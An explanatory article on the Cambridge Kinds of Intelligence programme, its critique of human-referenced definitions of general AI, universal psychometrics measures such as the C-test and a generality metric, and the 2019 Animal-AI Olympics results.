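# The Kinds of Intelligence programme at Cambridge and its critique of "human-level" AI

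## What is the Kinds of Intelligence programme, and what did it say about general AI in 2019?

The Kinds of Intelligence programme is a research group at the University of Cambridge that compares the minds of humans, other animals and machines. It is part of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which does interdisciplinary research on artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects. Several of the programme's members have argued that human performance is a poor general standard for judging machines, and have built other measures. They have no joint manifesto, and they differ in how far they would drop the human standard.

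The philosopher Huw Price was the centre's academic director in its early years. According to Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, the centre launched in October 2016 with core funding of £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley joined as partners. The Templeton World Charity Foundation also funded Kinds of Intelligence.

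On its page *Kinds of intelligence*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence describes the programme's aim as "mapping the space of possible intelligences", whether biological, artificial or hybrid. In such a space, intelligences can differ in many ways rather than being ranked on a single scale with humans near the top. The map's stated practical purpose is more conventional. It is meant to improve forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive and estimates of its benefits and risks. The group took general AI seriously from the start, but doubted that anyone had a good account of what "general" meant.

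The programme brought together people from several disciplines, according to an early staff list from the Cambridge Department of History and Philosophy of Science. Marta Halina, a philosopher of science, directed it. Henry Shevlin and Karina Vold, also philosophers, held research posts at Cambridge, and Matthew Crosby held one at Imperial. The list also included the psychologists Lucy Cheke and Alison Gopnik, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo from Valencia, and two professors of robotics.

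The programme has changed directors since then. Cheke, who has tested learning and memory in animals, children and adults, was director in 2022. The OECD's speaker page *Lucy Cheke* describes that work as stressing the "pattern, rather than sum, of performance", which is also a fair description of much of what the group has built. Shevlin took over in April 2023 and stepped down in June 2026, a month after starting a job at Google DeepMind, according to the CV *Henry Shevlin* (2026). Shevlin remains an associate director of the parent centre. John Burden, a computer scientist, was co-director during Shevlin's last years in the post, according to *John Burden*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA). Burden now appears to head the programme. Cheke and Hernández-Orallo run CAPAIBLE, a laboratory for testing AI systems, which Cambridge Advance Online's *Professor José Hernández-Orallo*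 lists as part of the programme.

### The terms of the dispute

*Human-level AI* is AI that matches humans, usually across most cognitive tasks. People who use the phrase often don't say which humans or which tasks they mean, though this matters a lot. For example, it is much harder to match a chess grandmaster than a casual player.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do a very wide range of tasks. Hernández-Orallo, Cheke and three co-authors recall in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021) that the term was meant to stress how narrow existing AI was, with algorithms that beat people at one narrow set of problems and could do nothing outside it. That criticism did not mention a human standard. But many definitions of AGI use what humans can do to set both the range of tasks and the level of performance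 required, which makes AGI nearly the same as human-level AI.

An *anthropocentric* view takes humans as the reference point for defining intelligence or judging how much of it a system has. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from outside the programme, argues that the ambition to build AGI rests on such a view, because it assumes that human intelligence is the "real" form. The paper adds that this premise leads people to shrink the definition of intelligence, each time machines master something, to whatever only humans can still do. Halina's group wanted to avoid the premise in its own work. A related project on creativity, funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, set out to compare animals and machines without "anthropocentric accounts of creativity".

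*Comparative cognition* is the experimental study of mental abilities across animal species. Researchers in this field have had to be strict about a distinction that AI research often blurs, between *performance*, which is what a creature does on a test, and *competence*, the ability the test is meant to reveal. In *Cognitive psychology for AI evaluation*, Konstantinos Voudouris, a researcher in the programme, illustrates the difference with a story from the Victorian naturalist George Romanes. Romanes's cat would jump up to a door, hang from the handle by one paw, press the latch with the other and kick the doorpost until the door swung open. The cat may have understood the latch, copied people, or found the trick by trial and error. All of these explanations fit what Romanes saw, and the only way to distinguish them is to change the door. A cat that understood latches could probably work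 a slightly different one, but a cat that had learned to respond to a door of a certain colour might fail if the door were repainted.

Voudouris gives a parallel case with large language models. Researchers gave several models a story in which a character reads the label "chocolate" on a bag full of popcorn without looking inside. The models correctly answered that the character would expect chocolate, which looked like *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe and want. But when another researcher made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, the models still answered chocolate, which suggests that their first answer was weak evidence of theory of mind.

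Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, discuss ToMnet, a neural network that learned to predict the movements of simple agents on a grid. It passed a false-belief test, in which the subject must predict the behaviour of someone who is wrong about the facts. Psychologists would say that ToMnet was reading behaviour and had no notion of beliefs. Shevlin and Halina count this as a discovery, because psychologists had long suspected that a subject could pass the standard tests by reading behaviour alone. They could not show this with animals because they never know an animal's full learning history, but researchers did know ToMnet's.

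### The argument of *The limits of machine intelligence*

In September 2019, four members of the programme, Shevlin, Vold, Crosby and Halina, set out their view of general AI in *The limits of machine intelligence*, a five-page essay in the molecular biology journal *EMBO Reports*. The essay offers a definition, criticises existing tests and proposes some better ones, but contains no experiment.

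Shevlin and colleagues begin by doubting that the everyday word "intelligence" refers to a single capacity. They then turn to the proposal in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two others coined the term "artificial intelligence" for machines whose behaviour people would call intelligent in a human. This definition is highly anthropocentric, but Shevlin and colleagues do not object to it on that ground. They call it a useful umbrella, and complain only that it fails to separate narrow intelligence from general intelligence.

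They define general intelligence as the ability to use the same core set of cognitive resources on a wide range of different tasks. On this account, a person is more intelligent than AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, because the person can apply the same mind to vastly more kinds of problem. Many animals also have general intelligence in this sense. Their examples include social learning in bees, navigation in migrating birds, and memory and tool use in the crow family. They see their account as close to that of the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

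By that definition, Shevlin and colleagues conclude, playing Go does not require general intelligence after all. AlphaGo learned by playing millions of games against itself and could not apply what it learned to anything else. The researchers say the same of chess, which IBM's Deep Blue had mastered in 1997, and of ImageNet (sorting photographs into categories), MNIST (reading handwritten digits) and the strategy game StarCraft, all of which measure skill at a narrow task. Other tests were meant to measure general intelligence. In the Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and in the Winograd schema, it must work out what a pronoun refers to. But Shevlin and colleagues write that the systems that did well on these tests typically used techniques that did not carry over to other problems.

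Dropping Go as a test of general intelligence was justified because AlphaGo could not transfer its skill, and transfer was already part of the definition before anyone looked at the program's results. If AlphaGo's success had been the only reason, this would have been another case of the shrinking definition, with each test dropped as soon as a machine passes it. The reasoning is sound, but it only identifies tests that a narrow system can pass. It leaves open which tests only a general system could pass, and the authors concede that the field was still looking for those.

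### Carrying a test from one mind to another

Comparing people's intelligence is already difficult, and Shevlin and colleagues note that eugenicists used early intelligence tests to oppress minorities. But most people have similar senses and hands, and broadly the same kinds of memory, so a single set of tasks can give a meaningful comparison.

Much of that common ground disappears when the comparison is across species. In the mirror test, an experimenter checks whether an animal recognises its own reflection, and the result means little for a species with poor eyesight. Tests of causal understanding often rely on tools. A primate can pick one up with its hand, an elephant with its trunk and an octopus with an arm, but a dolphin, a fish or a bird has to use its mouth, so the experimenter may need to design a different task. Inhibition, the capacity to hold back an impulse, can also affect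 results. An animal that understands a puzzle may still fail it because it cannot stop itself from lunging at the food, and the failure does not show which ability was missing.

Many tasks can still be used to compare species, because a great many animals see, find their way around and want to eat. Machines may not have even that much in common with animals or with one another. A program may have no body or appetite, and it shares no ancestor with animals. The four authors' most direct response was to create some common ground artificially through the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition they had just launched, which put artificial agents in a simulated physical world and set them tasks from animal research. They also made two suggestions for machines in general.

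One approach is to sort systems by the kinds of learning they can manage. Many organisms can learn by association, linking a cue to a reward. Fewer, including bees, lizards and dogs, can learn by watching others of their species. Fewer still, "perhaps" only humans and birds, can use causal reasoning to work out how to do a task. The authors hope to use such classes to build "intelligence profiles" with several dimensions, and then to draw up profiles for machines. A profile has an advantage over a single score because it can show that a system is strong in one respect and weak in another, where a single score would average the two. But the classes may not be as distinct as they look. The authors mention the psychologist Edward Thorndike's idea that associative learning underpins all animal behaviour, and note that researchers still argue about it. If Thorndike was right, causal reasoning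 would be an elaborate product of association, and the boundary between the classes would blur.

The other suggestion is to measure abstract features of how a system learns, such as whether it transfers information from one domain to another, retains what it has learned over long periods, and corrects its mistakes. Of all the proposals in the essay, this one depends least on what kind of system is being tested. A program without a body can't be tested on whether it copies another's movements, but both it and a pigeon can be tested on whether learning a second task wipes out the first. Neural networks lost earlier learning this way so often that researchers had a name for it, catastrophic forgetting.

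It is also unfinished, because measuring how well a system transfers what it knows requires a scale for how far apart the two tasks are, and the essay offers none. A crow and a chess program might each manage one step of transfer, but the two steps could be completely different. The essay nonetheless states that current AI did not come close to biological entities "on any of these metrics". This judgement is plausible for 2019, and the AlphaGo case supports it, but it was not based on measurement because the metrics did not yet exist.

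Six months before the *EMBO Reports* essay, Shevlin and Halina, two of the essay's four authors, published a paper on psychological terms. They suggested that the human vocabulary itself might be wrong for machines, a more radical idea than anything in the essay. Machine vision in 2019 needed far more examples than an animal does to learn a category, and small changes to an image could cause absurd errors, yet it beat people on some medical scans. Shevlin and Halina thought a new concept might describe this mixture of strengths and weaknesses better than "perception" does, and might also be useful for insects and octopuses.

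### The goal and the forecast

Although the essay gives much attention to bees and crows, it defines AGI by reference to people, as AI "capable of solving almost all tasks that humans can solve". A page later, the authors say that a machine with Legg and Hutter's capacity, success across many environments, would also be AGI. These are different targets, and the essay does not choose between them. A machine as versatile as a crow would have general intelligence in the authors' sense but would fail at almost every task that humans can solve. Conversely, a large enough bundle of specialised programs might solve most of those tasks without any common core of resources, and so without general intelligence as the authors define it.

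The authors mainly criticise how the field measured its progress. They largely accept the goal of general AI and see "no reason that AGI is in principle impossible", given that nature has already produced complex systems with general intelligence. When they say that machines fall short, they usually mean in comparison with animals. Their central claim is that the most ingenious AI of 2019 fell dramatically short of the flexibility found in many animals. This is a harsher criticism than saying that it fell short of humans, and it avoids the question of which humans to use as the standard.

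They were careful about how the gap might close. They saw progress on catastrophic forgetting, where researchers had learned to lock the parts of a network that mattered for an earlier task, and on learning from a handful of examples. But they judged these advances narrow too, because each improved performance on one specific problem and none was part of a single versatile system. They also raised the possibility that the first "artificial" general intelligence would be a person with very good software.

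They thought it was too early to say whether AI needed radically new ideas. Their argument that it might not draws on an old dispute about whether all operations of the mind are associations of ideas, as David Hume held. If something like Hume's view is true, then reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats what has earned it reward, already uses the right mechanism, and steady improvement might take AI most of the way to general intelligence. "It may be that using bigger networks with more compute is all we need," they wrote. But they also noted that nobody knew how animals achieve general intelligence, and that the parallel between animal learning and AI methods was imperfect.

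The authors expected the next decade to be crucial in settling the question. If adjustments to existing models and more computing power produced the flexible behaviour seen in animals, the gap between biological and artificial minds might narrow. If machines kept failing, researchers would have reason to think that brains use important methods they had not yet discovered, and would need to look for them in neuroscience. The authors did not say which outcome they expected. Large language models, which the essay never mentions, have since become the main test of whether adjusting and scaling up existing models is enough.

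## Can intelligence be measured without taking humans as the standard?

The *EMBO Reports* essay called for tests that would suit any kind of mind. José Hernández-Orallo, who belongs to the same programme, had been trying to build such tests since the late 1990s. He gathered the results in *The Measure of All Minds* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017), which proposes *universal psychometrics*. Ordinary psychometrics measures mental abilities and traits, mainly in humans. Universal psychometrics would measure them in any system that interacts with its surroundings, including animals, robots, chatbots and teams of people and machines, with humans as one special case. Hernández-Orallo wants to keep what psychologists have learned while rethinking their tools and giving them a basis in the theory of computation (*Preface*, 2017).

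### Three kinds of test and no common scale

Psychologists, animal researchers and AI researchers all test minds, but nobody can put their results on one scale. An IQ score shows where someone stands within a population. Testers set the average at 100, so a score of 115 means that someone did better than most comparable people. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, point out that this makes no sense for machines, because it is unclear which machines to average over. Animal researchers usually design different tests for different species. AI researchers hold contests on particular tasks, and even results from two successive editions of the same contest may not be comparable.

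Machines can also do well on a human test without having what the test measures in humans. In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe showed that a fairly simple program could score well on IQ tests. People who score well on such tests are usually good at many other things, but this program could do nothing else.

Testers often call a question hard if few people get it right. This measure has the same weakness as the IQ score, because it depends on who takes the test. It works as long as the population stays much the same, but anyone can add copies of a program to a population of machines. If someone added a thousand copies of a program that solves hard equations but cannot count, equations would become "easy" and counting "hard", though neither task had changed. Hernández-Orallo therefore wants to measure *intrinsic difficulty*, which comes from the task itself. It might be the number of things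 a solver has to remember, or the length of the shortest procedure that works.

### What "human-level" leaves open

In a blog post about the book, *Warning! Intelligence Not Included* (2017), Hernández-Orallo writes that the animal kingdom offers no "gold standard of intelligence". Human ability is not a fixed standard either. Technology enhances some people's abilities and lets other people's decline, and many people now work in groups that include machines. If a doctor diagnoses better with an AI system than without one, either result could count as the human level. A researcher could choose a definition, such as the performance of the median adult working without tools. Claims of "human-level" AI would then be testable, but only against one population at one time.

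In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, Hernández-Orallo (2020) argues that the phrase "human-level" implies a single scale with humans at the top, and gives no guidance about what lies above them. One program reached the maximum Pac-Man score of 999,990, nearly four times the best human score in the comparison, 266,330. This does not make it four times as good, because the game's designers chose the points arbitrarily. In CIFAR-10, a popular image-recognition test, people supplied the correct labels, so a machine can beat the average person only because that person sometimes disagrees with the people who did the labelling.

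He prefers tasks whose answers can be checked against what actually happens. A brain cancer diagnosis, for instance, can be checked by whether the patient develops cancer within a set period, whatever the experts predicted. Researchers can then work out what makes some cases harder than others, and measure doctors and machines on the same scale. But he concedes that some tasks can't be separated from people. A good translation has to affect its readers as the original affected its own readers, and it is hard to see how anyone could judge that without using humans as the reference.

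### The Turing test

In the Turing test, humans are both the model the machine must imitate and the judges of the imitation, and Hernández-Orallo objects to both roles. A test of resemblance measures "humanity", so a very intelligent machine could fail because it was unlike a person. The result also depends on the judge, since a machine may pass because it imitates well or because the judge is easily fooled. He does not blame Alan Turing, who wrote his 1950 paper mainly to answer arguments that intelligent machines were impossible.

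Human judges are a problem in other tests too. Someone has to write the questions and check the answers, and this can take as much thought as answering them. It is easy to see whether a robot has got out of a maze, but hard to say whether a poem has been translated well. As machines improve, fewer people can write hard enough questions or recognise correct answers.

His solution is to let machines do the judging as well. He takes the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fake images and another learns to spot them. In his version, the judge sets problems for the machine under test and looks for those that are neither too easy nor too hard. This would remove humans from both roles, but the judge would need a way to tell how hard a problem is without relying on how many people fail it.

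### Complexity as a starting point

The mathematics begins with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of symbols. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which is long but not complex, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. For most random strings of that length, the shortest program has to contain more or less the whole string.

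This idea gives a precise form to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. On an IQ test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. Legg and Hutter note that a longer formula with fourth powers also produces those four numbers, and then gives 58. People choose 10 because the rule behind it is simpler.

In the late 1990s, Hernández-Orallo used the same mathematics to build the *C-test*, a set of letter puzzles. In an easy one, the series a, d, g, j continues with m. In a harder one, a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g, because two series alternate, one running backwards through the alphabet and the other forwards in steps of two. A computer generated the puzzles, and a formula determined their difficulty, so no one had to count how many people failed. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe report that people's C-test scores correlated strongly with their scores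 on an ordinary IQ test.

So a measure of difficulty that made no reference to people was still informative about them. But the test covered only one kind of reasoning. A 2017 review of *The Measure of All Minds* on the Bayesian Investor blog notes that Sanghi and Dowe's 960-line program performs at human level on this kind of test "without resembling a breakthrough in AI". The reviewer also sees a small remaining cultural bias, since a solver has to know the order of the alphabet.

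### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter were more ambitious. They wanted to turn their definition of intelligence, as success across many environments, into a single number. An environment here is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game, a maze or a puzzle. They include every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as its total reward never exceeds 1. An agent's score is then:

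Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Σ adds up the results for all environments. 2^(−K) gives simpler environments more weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. An environment of complexity 3 has a weight of 1/8, and one of complexity 10 has a weight of 1/1,024.

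The formula doesn't refer to humans, and it ranks some familiar systems sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would earn a high reward at chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue would do badly in nearly all the others. A very basic program that repeats whatever has earned it rewards would score higher overall.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe admired the definition but did not think anyone could turn it into a good test. The weights fall so fast that the 16 or so simplest environments account for about 95% of the total, leaving about 5% for the interesting ones. Many simple environments are also useless for telling agents apart, because they give the same reward whatever the agent does.

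The weighting also has critics outside the programme. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging agents by their decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify the weights.

### Putting difficulty first

Hernández-Orallo departs from Legg and Hutter mainly by starting from the difficulty of a task instead of the complexity of its environment. The two can differ a lot. Legg and Hutter themselves described an environment that is very complex, because its program is long, but that always gives the maximum reward, so an agent can succeed by doing nothing. They agreed that it was natural to call a problem difficult when its simplest good solution is complex, but they weighted environments by complexity because they wanted to reward agents for using Occam's razor.

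In *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014), Hernández-Orallo derives a task's difficulty from the length of its solution, meaning the policy, or set of instructions, that an agent could follow to succeed. A tester first decides which levels of difficulty to cover and then chooses tasks at each level. The tester no longer has to assign a probability to every possible task, only decide how to choose among equally hard ones. This also stops a handful of trivial environments from dominating the score.

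### A measure of generality

Testing a system on tasks with a range of difficulties also shows how its successes are spread across that range. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Cheke and their co-authors examined this spread to separate *capability*, the level of difficulty a system can reach, from *generality*, how reliably it solves everything up to that level.

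They draw a curve showing the proportion of tasks that a system solves at each level of difficulty. Capability, written Ψ, is the area under the curve. They then calculate a second quantity, M, by multiplying the height of the curve at each point by the difficulty there and adding up the results, so that successes on hard tasks count for more. The *spread* of the system's successes is:

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

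Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread. If a system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. The authors also use a normalised version that runs from −1 to +1, which gives more manageable numbers.

Suppose that a test has 40 tasks, ten in each of four bands of difficulty, which cover the range from 0 to 4. Each of three systems solves 20 tasks:

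| System | Solved in each band, easiest first | Capability | M | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, all the easy tasks | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| B, a scattered set | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| C, only the hard tasks | 0, 0, 10, 10 | 2 | 6 | 2.83 | −1 |

Ordinary scoring would give all three 50%. Their capability is also the same, but A is much more predictable. If A can solve one task, it can solve any easier one, whereas B's success on an easy task can't be predicted from its success on a hard one.

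Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had objected that Legg and Hutter's measure would give a low score to a genius who was bad at simple things. The new measure also avoids this problem, because it gives separate numbers for capability and generality, and such a person can have high capability and low generality.

In a later analysis of the letter puzzles, two programs had that profile. They looked for regular steps through the alphabet, and they solved some difficult series but failed on simple ones with other patterns. They had high capability but were less general than most of the 48 people who had taken the test.

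The measure does not show why a system is scattered. System B might fail at random, or it might lack any knowledge of half the subjects on the test. The measure also cannot detect gaps that the test doesn't cover, so a chess program could look perfectly general on a test of only chess problems.

The choice of difficulty scale also matters. The paper compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, using two reasonable definitions of a hard flower. Under the first, a flower was hard if the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. Under the second, it was hard if a decision tree needed many steps to classify it. The most general program was different under each definition. Both scales are based on the task rather than on a population, but someone still has to choose between them.

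In practice, the authors could not always avoid using a population of agents to measure difficulty. Seven of the 13 analyses in their summary based difficulty on the results of other agents, for example in chess tournaments and video games. One analysis of Atari games used a human player as the reference.

### Which computer sets the scale?

Legg and Hutter admit that no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness show how to estimate the score instead. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replace Kolmogorov complexity with a version by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Computers can calculate this version, but it takes a great deal of computation. To find the complexity of a 15-symbol program, the C-test's designers had to run more than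 two trillion programs. Hernández-Orallo replies that they can do this work in advance, so the test itself can still be quick. In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), he adds that a difficulty formula can be useful for thinking about tasks even when calculating it would take too much computation.

A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. This matters little for Kolmogorov complexity, because one computer can imitate another with a translation program of fixed length. Legg and Hutter expected that length to be small for any reasonable machine.

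Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that intelligence scores have no such protection. For any behaviour that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent sticks to that behaviour, but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. One can design a reference computer on which this environment has a very short program, and therefore a huge weight. On that computer's scale, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. The same method can give AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference computer, a score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

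Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these computers are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Defining it as a computer with a short translation to some standard computer leaves open which computer should be the standard.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had seen part of the problem five years earlier. They proposed excluding environments in which an agent can get stuck in a state where nothing it does affects its rewards. This would rule out the environment that gives zero reward forever, but not one that gives almost zero forever, with tiny differences between actions, unless the tester also set a minimum for those differences. Starting from difficulty does not solve the problem either, because the length of a solution also depends on the language it is written in. In the C-test, Hernández-Orallo reduced the effect by leaving out puzzles that had a second explanation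 of similar complexity. He and Dowe claim only to have minimised the problem there.

### When a simple program matched people

*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2011) put these ideas into practice with a simplified test for people and machines. The player moved between connected cells on a screen, along with two other characters called Good and Evil. Good left rewards in the cells it visited, Evil left penalties, and each repeated a fixed pattern of moves. The player had to work out which was which and how they moved. Moving at random would earn an average of zero, and the best possible average was 1. The researchers used neutral symbols because an image such as a skull on Evil would have given people an advantage.

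Twenty students and staff from a university department took the test, each playing seven games with three to nine cells. The machine player was Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error which action brings the most reward in each situation. It played the same total number of games, 140, and averaged 0.259. The people averaged 0.237, and the difference was not statistically significant.

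Q-learning had some advantage because the researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings to find one that suited this kind of game. But they did not think this explained the result, and they did not conclude that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person. They blamed the test because its environments had simple patterns and no rich interaction, so people could not use much of what they know or their ability to deal with others. The later generality measure does not solve this problem either. When Hernández-Orallo, Cheke and their co-authors applied it to the same data, the people and machines had similar capability, and the machines came out as more general.

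A universal test is supposed to measure intelligence without using humans as the standard, yet the researchers rejected this one largely because it failed to rank humans above a simple algorithm, Q-learning. They can fairly reply that Q-learning is limited in ways that have nothing to do with people, since it starts each problem from scratch and needs a great deal of practice. But they are then judging the test by an idea of intelligence that comes from outside the mathematics, and most people get that idea from humans and other animals.

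They proposed to fix this by choosing environments that give more weight to social skills and to building on earlier knowledge. In the book, this became the "Darwin–Wallace distribution". In an endorsement on the publisher's page, Dowe explains it as testing things in the kind of environment in which they have evolved to survive. Such tests might separate people from Q-learning more clearly. They would also favour minds that evolved among other minds, so the standard would still be a particular group, though a wider one than humans.

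### Ratiocentrism

In *Rooting for Ratiocentrism* (2017), a chapter near the end of the book, Hernández-Orallo considers "using intelligence as a reference, instead of humanity". He applies this to who counts as a person, and asks whether rights such as the vote should depend on behavioural features. The obvious objection is that this replaces one favoured group with another. The new standard may be worse, because a society that ranks its members by intelligence could treat some humans as lesser persons.

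Hernández-Orallo calls the position "unconventional and perhaps (politically) incorrect", and admits that even the questions are uncomfortable. He argues that if a ratiocentric future came about, much would depend on measuring minds accurately, but he does not claim to show that such a future is likely or better than the alternatives.

Universal psychometrics does not need ratiocentrism. A researcher can measure humans and machines on one scale without using it to decide who has rights, just as a doctor can measure height without thinking that tall people deserve more rights. The charge of favouritism has more force against the measures themselves, which treat intelligence mainly as finding patterns and earning rewards, tasks computers are built to do. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe acknowledge the dispute over whether intelligence is all about prediction and compression. They report the reply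 that finding patterns also requires memory and deduction, but accept that testing pattern-finding alone is too narrow. Hernández-Orallo has wanted to add tests of other abilities since the C-test.

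## What did the Animal-AI Olympics test, and how did the agents do?

The Animal-AI Olympics, which members of the programme ran in 2019, took most of its tasks from laboratories that study animals, whereas universal psychometrics starts from the theory of computation. Crosby, Beyret and Halina announced the competition in *The Animal AI Olympics*, where they pointed out that even AlphaZero, AlphaGo's more versatile successor, needed extensive retraining for each new game. An animal in an unfamiliar apparatus can often work out how to get the food. The organisers wanted to know whether an artificial agent could do the same, so they kept the tests secret.

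### An arena for animal tests

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes the simulated arena, a small fenced square with gravity, friction and collisions. The agent is a ball that can roll forwards and backwards and turn. It can climb ramps and push boxes, but it can't jump or hold anything. It sees the arena through one camera, as a grid of coloured pixels, and it senses its own speed. Green and yellow balls serve as food. Touching a red ball or a red patch of floor brings a penalty and ends the trial. The agent also loses a little reward at every step, which gives it a reason to hurry, as hunger does for a laboratory animal.

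Unlike a rat, a program may start out unable to move around or avoid obstacles, so the organisers gave entrants a "playground" with the same objects as the tests, where they could build any practice arenas they liked.

*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes the tests. There were 300 tasks in 12 categories, and each task had three slightly different versions, for a total of 900 tests. An agent passed a test if its total reward at the end was above a set threshold. Sixty teams worked on their agents for four months. When they submitted one, they learned only how many tests it had passed.

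In one of the detour tasks, for example, food lies inside a transparent tube placed side-on to the agent. The agent can see the food, but the tube's openings are at the far left and right, so it has to turn away from the food, travel to one end and go in. The task is meant to isolate the ability to resist heading straight for a visible reward and take a longer route instead.

It also blocks some shortcuts. An agent that steers towards the colour of food will run into the side of the tube. An agent that has memorised a winning series of moves should fail too, because its developers never saw the task and the three versions differ. The introductory tests are a further check, because failing a detour means little if the agent can't reach food in the open. Chance is harder to exclude, since an agent that bumped along the tube until it fell in at the end would also get the food, though the time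 limit and the penalty for each step make this less likely to succeed.

### The 2019 results

For comparison, the organisers wrote a simple agent by hand. It added up the colours on the left and right of its view, then moved towards food and away from penalties. It had no memory and did not learn. The table gives the percentage of tests passed. "Mean" covers only the entrants that beat the hand-coded agent overall, and "best" is the highest score any entrant reached in that category.

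| Category | What the agent has to do | Hand-coded agent | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | Deal with the arena's basic elements separately | 56.7 | 61.0 | 75.6 |
| Y-mazes | Choose between two visible options | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Detours | Go round a barrier to reach food | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Radial mazes | Search several arms without going back to empty ones | 7.4 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
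| Spatial elimination | Find hidden food by ruling out where it can't be | 0.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 |
| Delayed gratification | Give up a reward now for a better one later | 32.1 | 29.0 | 50.0 |
| Support and gravity | Get food that falls or rests on other objects | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
| Object permanence | Keep track of food that goes out of sight | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Numerosity | Choose the larger amount of food | 41.1 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
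| Tool use | Push objects to get at food | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |
| Weak generalisation | Cope with new colours and unexpected layouts | 26.7 | 35.0 | 54.4 |
| Internal models | Carry on when the lights go out | 28.9 | 40.5 | 57.8 |

The hand-coded agent, which only chased a colour, passed no test of detours, spatial elimination or object permanence, so the entrants' modest scores there reflect something more than colour-chasing. The entrants scored much higher on the Y-maze tests, but their mean score was less than four points above the hand-coded agent's. The numerosity tests have a similar weakness, because a larger pile of food usually fills more of the view with the right colour, and an agent may choose it without doing anything like counting.

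Most entrants used deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network through rewards. The winning agent, Trrrrr by Denys Makoviichuk, used a standard algorithm of this type called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and its network included a form of memory. Makoviichuk built practice arenas by hand, trained the agent in them, watched how it behaved in separate tests he had made, and then adjusted the arenas, the algorithm or the rewards. For example, he added a small reward for moving upwards, which made the agent seek out ramps.

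This helped with some tests, but the knowledge that ramps are useful came from Makoviichuk. It also caused a problem in a later test where food had dropped into a hole, and researchers saw Trrrrr circling on a large ramp instead of searching.

### When a failure misleads

On the support and gravity tests, entrants scored on average ten points below the hand-coded agent. When Crosby and colleagues watched the entrants, they found that many did not recognise food in the top half of their view, probably because the food had mostly been on the ground during practice. The low scores therefore may not show that the entrants were especially bad at understanding how objects fall.

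If an agent doesn't recognise the food, its score is a fair record of its performance but doesn't show whether it can predict where the food will land. The hand-coded agent's 40.7% doesn't show any grasp of gravity either, because that agent had no means of predicting anything. A control test with food high up but nothing to predict would have helped to distinguish failure to recognise the food from failure to predict where it will land.

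Psychologists have made the same mistake with living subjects. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. Yet babies look longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support, which suggests that they expected it to fall. They may drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

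Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz discuss another case, involving dogs, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*. In early tests, an experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved the container, left the reward somewhere new and then showed the dog that the container was empty. Dogs often failed to find the reward, and researchers concluded that they lacked object permanence. Later work showed that the container distracted them, and other tests now suggest that they do have object permanence.

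### Average and spread

Crosby and colleagues also asked whether the agents were good at many things or only a few. They plotted each agent's average score across the categories, leaving out the introductory one, against the standard deviation of its category scores, which measures how much those scores varied.

Suppose two agents are tested on four categories and both average 30%. The first scores 30% in every category, so its standard deviation is 0. The second scores 60% in two categories and 0% in the others, so its standard deviation is 30 points. Both have the same position on the horizontal axis, but the second is much higher on the plot. A curve at the top marks the extreme specialist, which passes everything in some categories and nothing in the rest. At an average of 30%, its standard deviation would be about 46 points.

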